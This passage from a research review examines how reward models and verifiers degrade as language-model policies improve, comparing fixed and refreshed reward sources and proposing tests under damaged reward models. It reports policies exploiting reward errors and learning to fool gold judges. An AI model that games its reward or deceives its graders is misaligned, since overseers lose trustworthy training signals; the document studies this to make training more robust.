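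The weaker models often contradicted themselves or made other obvious errors. The stronger ones tended to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the solution looked sound. The verifiers' ability to recognise correct answers changed much less, and improved slightly when stronger models wrote the solutions.

A drop from 68% to 17% in the share of wrong answers that the verifier catches could severely affect training. The average difference in reward between correct and wrong answers, J, can't exceed that share, so its maximum would fall from 0.68 to 0.17.

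However, Zhou and colleagues compared different models, not one policy at different stages of training. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B differ far more than a policy usually changes in one training run. Errors in the answer key could also exaggerate the contrast, since they would make up a larger share of a strong model's apparent mistakes. The result is still a good reason to expect a verifier to weaken as the policy improves, but it doesn't show how fast. A larger verifier may not solve the problem. When the answers came from strong models, filtering them with GPT-4o helped little more than filtering them with Qwen2.5-7B.

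Gupta and Joshi describe one case of such a decline during training. A judge graded medical answers against lists of criteria, and the researchers checked the criteria that the policy newly earned credit for. The share of these credits that were mistaken grew from 39% to 65% with a weak judge but showed no such trend with a strong one.

### A fixed and a refreshed reward source

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) directly compares a fixed reward source with a refreshed one. The policy, Qwen3.8-27B, suggests changes to the training recipe of a small language model, such as a different learning-rate schedule. The gold reward is the improvement that the researchers measure when they train the small model with those changes. During reinforcement learning, instead of training the small model, they used a proxy reward from another language model, GPT-6-sol,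 which predicted the improvement given the results of 100 real experiments in its prompt.

In the fixed version, these 100 records stayed the same for all 128 training steps. In the refreshed version, the researchers paused after steps 16, 40, 64 and 96, ran real experiments on 31 to 38 of the policy's highest-scoring suggestions, and added the results to the prompt. GPT-6-sol's parameters did not change in either version. To measure reliability, the researchers tested four suggestions for each of 60 research situations kept out of training.

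The fixed source ordered 72% of pairs correctly at step 16 and 37% at step 128. Of the suggestions that it reinforced, 18% were worse than their group's average at step 16 and 55% at step 128. The refreshed source still ordered 61% of pairs correctly at step 128. The fixed source's accuracy probably fell below 50% because the policy had learned to make the suggestions that the source overrated. If the suggestions had only become more alike, its accuracy should have drifted towards 50%.

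One such suggestion changed how much text a family of small models processed before each update. None of the original records covered it, and the fixed source gave it a positive score although it usually did harm. Its share of the policy's suggestions for that family rose from 30% to 79% by step 64. In the refreshed version, the first batch of real experiments tested it seven times, and it made the model worse in five of them. The source then penalised it, and its share fell to 8%.

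Comparing the two versions at the end of training mixes two effects, because each policy by then made different suggestions. Lin and colleagues separated them by scoring the refreshed version's suggestions with both sets of records:

| Training step | Pairs ordered correctly, original records | Pairs ordered correctly, latest records |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 49% | 64% |
| 96 | 46% | 61% |
| 128 | 44% | 61% |

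The original records worked poorly even for a policy trained mostly on newer ones, so much of the decline seems to come from the change in the suggestions. Training a policy directly against the fixed source made the decline worse, which would explain why the source's accuracy on that policy's suggestions was even lower, at 37%.

The refreshed source also had more records, so the researchers ran a version without refreshing that had 100 extra records from the start, chosen at random from older experiments. After 96 steps, when both had used 200 real experiments, the average improvement was 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte of text (a measure of how well a model predicts text) with refreshing and 14.8 without. A third version refreshed the records with randomly chosen suggestions from the current policy, and its average improvement was only 10.8, so recent data alone were evidently not enough.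 Testing the highest-scoring suggestions corrected the errors that training was about to reinforce, whereas random tests often missed them. One random test introduced an error when a change happened to help one small model, because the change then earned high scores for other models that it harmed.

These results may not apply directly to an ordinary reward model, which developers would have to retrain on the new data. Lin and colleagues also used no KL penalty to keep the policy close to its starting point. Their error estimates reflect variation between research situations, not between training runs, so repeating the training could change the size of the differences.

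### Reward sources that stayed accurate

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge remained accurate without being updated. The paper compared the judge's scores with an answer key on 25,600 responses that Qwen3-1.7B wrote during training. The average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps, so the policy did not earn undeserved rewards on average. A longer run might have turned out differently, since the policy in Wang and colleagues' experiments with biased judges took up to 478 steps to begin exploiting a bias. The faulty Python tests in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* remained stable over a longer run of 800 steps.

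Reward accuracy can also recover. He and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on an arithmetic puzzle and had each policy check its own solutions. The accuracy of these checks dropped around step 200, apparently because the policy was exploiting them, but then rose and stabilised above 50%. The true reward kept increasing. Checking whether an expression equals a target number is much easier than finding one that does, so this kind of self-scoring is probably safer than majority voting.

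### What refreshing costs

Refreshing cost far less than using the gold reward throughout. Lin and colleagues estimate that testing all 25,600 suggestions in a typical run would cost over $16 million. The 100 experiments in the first three refreshes cost about $15,500 at the prices they used, almost as much as the $16,100 they spent on computing time to train the policy.

In RLHF, the main expense of each refresh would be new human comparisons, and nobody has established how often they are needed. Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments suggest that the frequency depends on how quickly the policy can exploit the error. For some biases, using a correct verifier at every tenth step was enough, while others required one at every second step. Choosing carefully what to label can reduce the cost. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented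 a majority-vote policy from collapsing when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

### Does refreshing prevent the decline or delay it?

Updating the reward source doesn't keep it reliable if the update adds no outside information. A majority vote stays current because it uses the policy's latest answers at every step, but it still collapses. The same seems to be true of self-certainty, which rewards the policy's own confidence. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the policy exploited a fixed self-certainty scorer at around step 100, while a scorer updated with the policy held up for all 150 steps. In longer runs elsewhere, the updated version also collapsed.

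This is a reason for caution about methods that improve a reward model without new labels. *The Flip Side of RLHF* proposes one that uses the reward model's own scores to sort the policy's responses into good and bad, discards the ambiguous ones, and trains the reward model on the rest. This may sharpen distinctions that the reward model already makes correctly. But if the reward model mistakenly gives high scores to responses with a particular flaw, those responses will be among the good examples.

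Outside information can do more. Gupta and Joshi report that when a policy had to prove its majority answer in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, before earning the reward, it did about as well as a policy trained with correct answers. For one model, the two policies averaged 35.4 and 35.6 over nine benchmarks. Such a check applies throughout training, whereas Lin and colleagues supplied true results only at intervals, and errors returned in between. At step 96, just before the fourth refresh, the refreshed source still overestimated the average normalised reward by 0.85, compared with about 2.0 for the fixed source. By step 128, the refreshed source's overestimate had fallen to 0.17. Refreshing held off the decline for 128 steps, but the policy would probably have begun to exploit new errors if the refreshes had stopped.

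## How should a training method be tested with degraded reward models?

A good test trains language models with a new method and with a baseline, using the same deliberately damaged reward models for both, and measures how much gold reward each method loses. It needs several kinds of damage, because a method that works well with random noise may do badly when the reward model is biased. It also needs more training runs than most of the experiments described so far. If repeated runs of one method vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference between methods takes about nine runs of each.

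### Setting up the comparison

Researchers can follow Gao and colleagues and train a proxy on gold-reward labels for, say, 100,000 response pairs, then use it as the undamaged reward model. They then make damaged versions of the proxy and run both methods against each version, with the same starting policy and the same prompts.

Everything except the damage to the reward model should stay the same. When Aouad and colleagues compared clean labels with noisy ones, they used the same initial parameters for the proxy reward model, the same sequence of comparisons and the same evaluation responses. One set of random label flips can produce an unusually good or bad reward model by chance, so it is better to draw a new set for each repetition and use that set for both methods.

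The results also need reference points. Training each method on the gold reward shows how much it can gain on the task. Training it on random rewards, for example by shuffling the real scores among responses, shows how much it gains from a reward with no information. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that models could improve even with random rewards on tasks that already suited them, and that this fit mattered more than contamination alone. Each combination of model and task therefore needs its own random-reward run. The model's score before this training shows whether the training made it worse.

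### Seven kinds of damage

The levels in this table are suggestions, and each kind of damage also needs a run with the undamaged reward model.

| Damage | Possible levels | Real fault it imitates | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer comparisons | 30,000, 10,000 or 3,000 | A small labelling budget | Whole types of prompt missing from the data |
| Flipped labels | 10%, 20% or 30% | Careless annotators | Disagreement concentrated on hard pairs |
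| Smaller reward model | 1/2, 1/5 or 1/10 of the parameters | Saving on computation | Faults that models of every size share |
| Random noise on scores | 0.25, 0.5 or 1 times the scores' standard deviation | A judge whose verdicts vary | Errors that a policy can learn to exploit |
| Compressed scores | Gaps among the top half of scores divided by 2, 4 or 8 | Difficulty telling good from excellent | Wrong rankings |
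| Injected bias | A feature in 0.1%, 1% or 10% of starting responses, with a bonus of 0.5, 1 or 2 standard deviations | A taste for length or flattery | Biases that nobody thought to inject |
| Outdated reward model | Comparisons from one, two or three training stages earlier | Developers who stop collecting labels | Changes in what users ask for |

Flipping labels can change a reward model's biases as well as its accuracy. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) flipped labels in HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons. Flipping 10% of them lowered the reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. Flipping 50% removed all the information from the labels, yet the correlation between length and reward rose from 0.16 to 0.39. A researcher who only meant to add random error could therefore also add a bias towards long answers. Measuring this correlation for each damaged reward model before training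 a language model on it would reveal the bias.

Papers also define noise rate differently. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports 75.7% accuracy on RewardBench when half of the training labels were arbitrary, and 53.2% when all of them were. With only two possible labels, an arbitrary one is right half the time, so "50% noise" here means that a quarter of the labels are wrong. The paper also found that accuracy hardly changed under a systematic shift in the labels. Either the shift did little damage or the benchmark didn't measure the damage, and only training a policy would show which.

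Flipping labels uniformly is also unrealistic. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement. Aouad and colleagues made their label noise depend on the gap in gold reward, which is more realistic.

Training a reward model on less data may be much the same test as making it smaller. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data. A researcher could check this by comparing two reward models with equal loss, one smaller and one trained on less data, and perhaps then drop one of the two kinds of degradation.

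Compressing all the scores equally is mainly a check on the experiment itself, because it only acts like a larger KL coefficient β, and an ideal policy's results should be identical at equal KL. Testing the method requires compressing only part of the range, though even this leaves best-of-N unchanged. Other kinds of damage can also change the scale of the scores. Gao and colleagues rescaled their proxies' scores to fit a validation set after the experiments, and doing this before training would keep scale from affecting the other tests.

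To inject a bias, researchers need a feature that a simple program can detect. They should try at least one feature that usually appears in good responses and one that usually appears in bad responses, because rewarding these two kinds of features had very different effects in the trigger experiments.

Real reward models have several faults at once. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) combines five in its simulated labels: uneven attention to different moments, random choices between close options, outright mistakes, refusals to judge two poor options, and ties. This mixture is more realistic than a single fault, but a poor result would not show which fault caused it. Faults can also interact. Egashira and colleagues combined a verifier that wrongly rewarded the word "Certainly" with a rule that rejected answers in English. The Qwen policy switched to Chinese, which also suppressed the rewarded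 word, so training was delayed but did not stall. It makes sense to test each fault alone first and then try one or two combinations.

When the reward comes from a verifier, researchers can put wrong answers in the answer key instead. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) did this for a chosen share of 2,048 training questions, replacing each correct answer with the model's most common wrong answer across 96 sampled responses. This is a harder test than inserting random wrong answers, because the policy would rarely give those answers and so would rarely be rewarded for them. Qwen models could still improve on new questions when nearly all the training answers were wrong, while Llama models tended to earn high training rewards but generalise poorly.

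### Testing a fault that occurred naturally

Injected faults are easy to control but may not resemble the faults in a real reward. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, by Chuyifei Zhang, instead compares training with rewards from the original MBPP tests to training with rewards from an extended set of about 105 tests per task. Zhang used the same seeds, training settings, compute and 250 training tasks for both, so only the tests differed.

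Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions to each task from the model and measured how often solutions that passed the original tests failed the extended ones. This rate predicted which tasks would reward wrong programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

Zhang also used the untrained models to find out where the errors came from, examining 11 tasks that persistently rewarded wrong programs. On 9 of them, the typical wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' falsely accepted solutions as among the trained models'. Training therefore seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching the policy to exploit the tests. A researcher who looked only at the trained policy could have mistaken these errors for exploitation.

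### Equal KL and equal compute

A method can seem robust just because it optimises weakly. To rule this out, researchers should save the policy at regular intervals, measure its KL and gold reward each time, and compare the methods at the same KL values, such as 2, 5 and 10 nats.

KL is an imperfect measure of optimisation across different algorithms, so it is useful to also compare gold reward at equal proxy reward. If the same method does better both at equal KL and at equal proxy reward, the result is less likely to depend on how the researchers measured optimisation.

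Comparing whole curves is also better than comparing single points. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, correcting for length changed the win rate at a given KL but did not prevent the win rate from declining later. A comparison at a single KL could have missed that decline.

Equal compute means the same total compute for generating responses, scoring them and updating the policy. If the new method uses five reward models, the baseline should get as much compute in total, perhaps by using one larger reward model. Researchers should also choose each method's settings using the undamaged reward model and then keep them fixed. Tuning a method on the gold reward at every level of damage would use information that a developer doesn't have.

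### Relative sensitivity

Let G(s) be the average gold reward of policies trained at damage level s, with s = 0 for the undamaged reward model. A method's relative sensitivity is the gold reward that it loses divided by the gold reward that the baseline loses:

relative sensitivity = (G_method(0) − G_method(s)) / (G_baseline(0) − G_baseline(s))

A value of 1 means both methods lose the same amount, and 0.5 means the new method loses half as much. The table shows an invented example in which the untrained model has a gold score of 50.

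| Damage (invented figures) | Method | None | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on scores | Baseline | 62 | 61 | 60 | 58 |
| | New method | 64 | 64 | 63 | 62 |
| | Relative sensitivity | – | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Flipped labels | Baseline | 62 | 61 | 59 | 56 |
| | New method | 64 | 63 | 61 | 58 |
| | Relative sensitivity | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Injected bias | Baseline | 62 | 60 | 56 | 50 |
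| | New method | 64 | 61 | 53 | 42 |
| | Relative sensitivity | – | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

With flipped labels, the new method is 2 points better at every level of degradation. Because this gap is constant, it reflects the method's ordinary advantage rather than robustness. With noise added to the scores, the new method's lead grows from 2 points to 4 as the noise increases, because its performance falls less.

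When bias is injected into the reward model, the new method does better than the other method with a good reward model but worse with a badly biased one, and at the highest level of bias it does worse than no training at all. The better choice for a developer therefore depends on how biased their reward model is. Testing only with noise added to the scores would have led to the conclusion that the new method was half as sensitive to reward errors.

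Whether two methods' curves look parallel or divergent depends partly on the scale, since a drop of 6 points from 98 may not mean the same as a drop of 6 from 62. A crossing is more informative because the better method changes at that point.

Relative sensitivity should always appear alongside the scores. A method that learns nothing has a relative sensitivity of 0 because it has no gains to lose. If damaging the reward model wipes out everything both methods learned, the ratio mostly reflects how much each gained with the undamaged one.

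In *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) trained policies for simulated robots with rewards changed so that moving backwards could also earn reward. They increased the size of the change step by step and compared their method with a baseline, using five runs of each. For Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot, the new method's score fell from 3,386 to −188 and the baseline's from 2,862 to −260. The new method scored higher both times but lost 1.15 times as many points as the baseline (its relative sensitivity), although the paper describes it as degrading less overall. The scores with the unchanged reward are uncertain by about 300 points each, so the ratio is not clearly different from 1. A smaller change that left the baseline with some of its ability would have been a more informative test of this robot.

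To calculate relative sensitivity, a paper has to report results for both methods with and without damage. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) does this for DPO and two more robust variants, testing each without noise and at two levels of noise. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* shows why a clean baseline matters. With 50% noise, none of the improved algorithms beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2% on all the benchmarks, and all were 3.1% to 7.3% worse than GRPO trained on clean data.

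### Why Gaussian noise is not enough

Papers on new training methods sometimes test robustness by adding Gaussian noise (independent errors from a normal distribution) to the reward scores. In *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025) did this for a method that learns from a fixed set of scored responses. They standardised the scores to a standard deviation of 1, then added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.5 or 1.

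With the most noise, the six trained models' win rates against a supervised baseline, as judged by GPT-4o, fell by 4.1 to 5.4 points. With the least noise, all six were higher than without noise, so some of the variation probably had another cause. The test left out KTO and DRO, the rival methods in the paper's main comparison, so it can't show whether the new method is less sensitive to noise than they are.

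In theory, the method should tolerate this noise. It trains the policy by minimising the squared difference between log(π/π_ref) and (r − V)/τ, where r is the response's score, V is the same for every response to a prompt, and τ sets the strength of optimisation. Squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average target. Zero-mean noise doesn't change the differences between responses' average targets, so with enough data the policy would learn the same preferences as it would without the noise. Other methods that minimise squared error in this way would have the same advantage.

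A bias in the reward model changes the target. If flattering responses get a bonus of b, their target rises by b/τ, and more data only makes the policy fit the wrong target more closely. At the paper's setting of τ = 1, a bonus of one standard deviation would multiply the odds of a flattering response relative to an otherwise equal one by 2.7.

Independent Gaussian noise also can't reproduce overoptimisation when quality is normally distributed, as the formula that Gao and colleagues derived for that case implies.

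*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports a similar test of a method that uses rewards to guide a model as it writes. With added noise of standard deviation 1, the method scored 3.31 and 3.40 in two evaluations, compared with 3.33 and 3.40 without noise. The ordinary method scored 3.14 and 3.31 with noise, but the table does not include its scores without noise. The new method might therefore have the same lead without noise, as in the invented example with flipped labels.

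### How many runs are enough?

Training the same method twice rarely gives exactly the same result, so researchers have to separate the effect of the method from chance. For a difference D between two methods whose runs have a standard deviation of SD, the usual estimate of the number of runs per method is

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / D²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm if the methods are equally good, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size D (80% power). With SD = 1.5 and D = 2, the result is 8.8, or about nine runs per method. This rises to ten because researchers must estimate the standard deviation from the same runs. Detecting a 1-point difference would take about 36 runs per method. With five runs per method, the smallest difference researchers could reliably detect is about 3 points, and with three runs it is about 4.6.

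Measuring a difference in sensitivity takes more runs, because it involves four averages instead of two. Detecting that one method loses 2 points more than another takes about 18 runs in each of four groups, or 72 in total. A ratio is also unreliable when the baseline loses little. With nine runs per group in the invented example, the baseline's 1-point loss under low noise would have a 95% interval of roughly −0.4 to 2.4, so the relative sensitivity would be almost meaningless. The ratio of 1.8 under a strong bias would be more reliable, with an interval of about 1.6 to 2.1.

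Pairing the runs can reduce the number needed. If both methods use the same seeds and the same degraded reward models, and their scores correlate at 0.5, about seven pairs are enough to detect a 2-point difference. Scoring more responses from each policy makes its score more precise, but does not replace additional training runs.

The full design would take 420 runs, not counting the reference runs, because it tests two methods ten times each on seven kinds of damage at three levels. To limit the computation, researchers could start with small models and a few runs per setting, then repeat the most important comparisons with new seeds. They should also name the main comparison in advance, because 21 independent comparisons at the 5% level have a 66% chance of producing at least one false positive even if the methods are equally sensitive.

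In a small experiment, Zhang decided before training to call the original tests harmless on average if the loss was below 1.5 points. With five runs per set of tests, the estimated loss was 0.20 points, with an upper limit of 0.75, well within that margin. But the experiment could not reliably detect a loss between about 0.2 and 1.5 points. After seeing the data, Zhang also found that the original tests seemed to lower scores by 1.6 points on the held-out tasks whose tests were faulty. P-values that allowed for 106 reasonable ways of choosing those tasks ranged from 0.09 to 0.39, so the apparent loss could easily have been chance.

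### What to report

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for training with verifiers, and most of it applies equally well to reward models. The table lists its main items and some of the evidence for them.

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The verifier's version and settings, and the grader used for evaluation | Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct rewrites |
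| False-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training | Error rates can change as the policy changes |
| Gold reward beside training reward, at the best and final checkpoints | Training reward can rise while quality falls |
| Success in one try and in several, with results for each problem | In one study, models lost 21.6% of problems and newly learned 0.7% while average accuracy was flat or rose |
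| Results for more than one model family | Of 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model |
| Random-reward and format-reward baselines, a contamination probe, and problems newer than the model | Some models improve on old benchmarks with almost any reward |

A format-reward baseline rewards a response only for having the right layout. Under the protocol, researchers should also report the number of seeds or the variation between runs, and try to fool a model-based verifier. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) notes that papers almost never report the verifier's configuration, even though measured accuracy depends on it.

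In a degradation test, the reward model's error rates on each policy's own outputs can also help explain why one method did better. If the better method's policy rarely triggers errors, the method has avoided them. If errors are as common as with the other method but the policy still improves, the method has tolerated them, and might also tolerate a different fault. These rates are unreliable when measured on few responses, since finding no false positives among four passing answers is still consistent with a true rate of 60%.

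### When the gold model has the same biases

A gold model that shares the proxy's biases can hide damage. Suppose the proxy gives flattering responses a bonus of 1.0 and the gold model gives them 0.8. The experiment would measure an error of only 0.2, and a policy that became more flattering could appear to improve. A method that exploited the shared bias more effectively would then look more robust.

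Using several gold judges helps less when their errors are correlated. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which the errors of nine frontier judges were so correlated that their combined votes were equivalent to about two independent ones. They also describe policies trained with reasoning judges that learned to fool the gold judge too, reaching an 89.6% win rate on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard.

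Researchers can partly avoid this problem by using a gold model from a different family, trained on different data. Before injecting a bias, they can add the chosen feature to a few hundred fixed responses and check that the gold score does not rise. During training, they can count how often the policy produces the feature, which does not require a gold model.

*Where the Verifier Fails* describes a way to find errors in answer checkers without using another model as a judge. A checker has made a mistake if it rejects an equivalent rewrite of a correct answer or accepts a rewrite that changes the answer's meaning. This method finds only the errors that such rewrites can produce.

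Even extensive tests are an imperfect standard. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded solutions from the main model's training that passed the original Python tests but failed the extended ones. Only about 48% were verifiably wrong. Most of the others failed because of faults in the extended tests or in how they were run, such as invalid inputs or time limits. Earlier versions of the audit had put this share at 69% and then 60%, so a quick check would have overstated how many solutions were wrong.

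When no exact check exists, researchers can ask people to compare the two methods' final responses at one or two levels of reward model degradation. Distinguishing a 55% preference from an even split with 80% power takes about 780 independent comparisons, far fewer than are used to train a proxy reward model. But people can share the reward model's biases, so they need enough time and information to check the responses.
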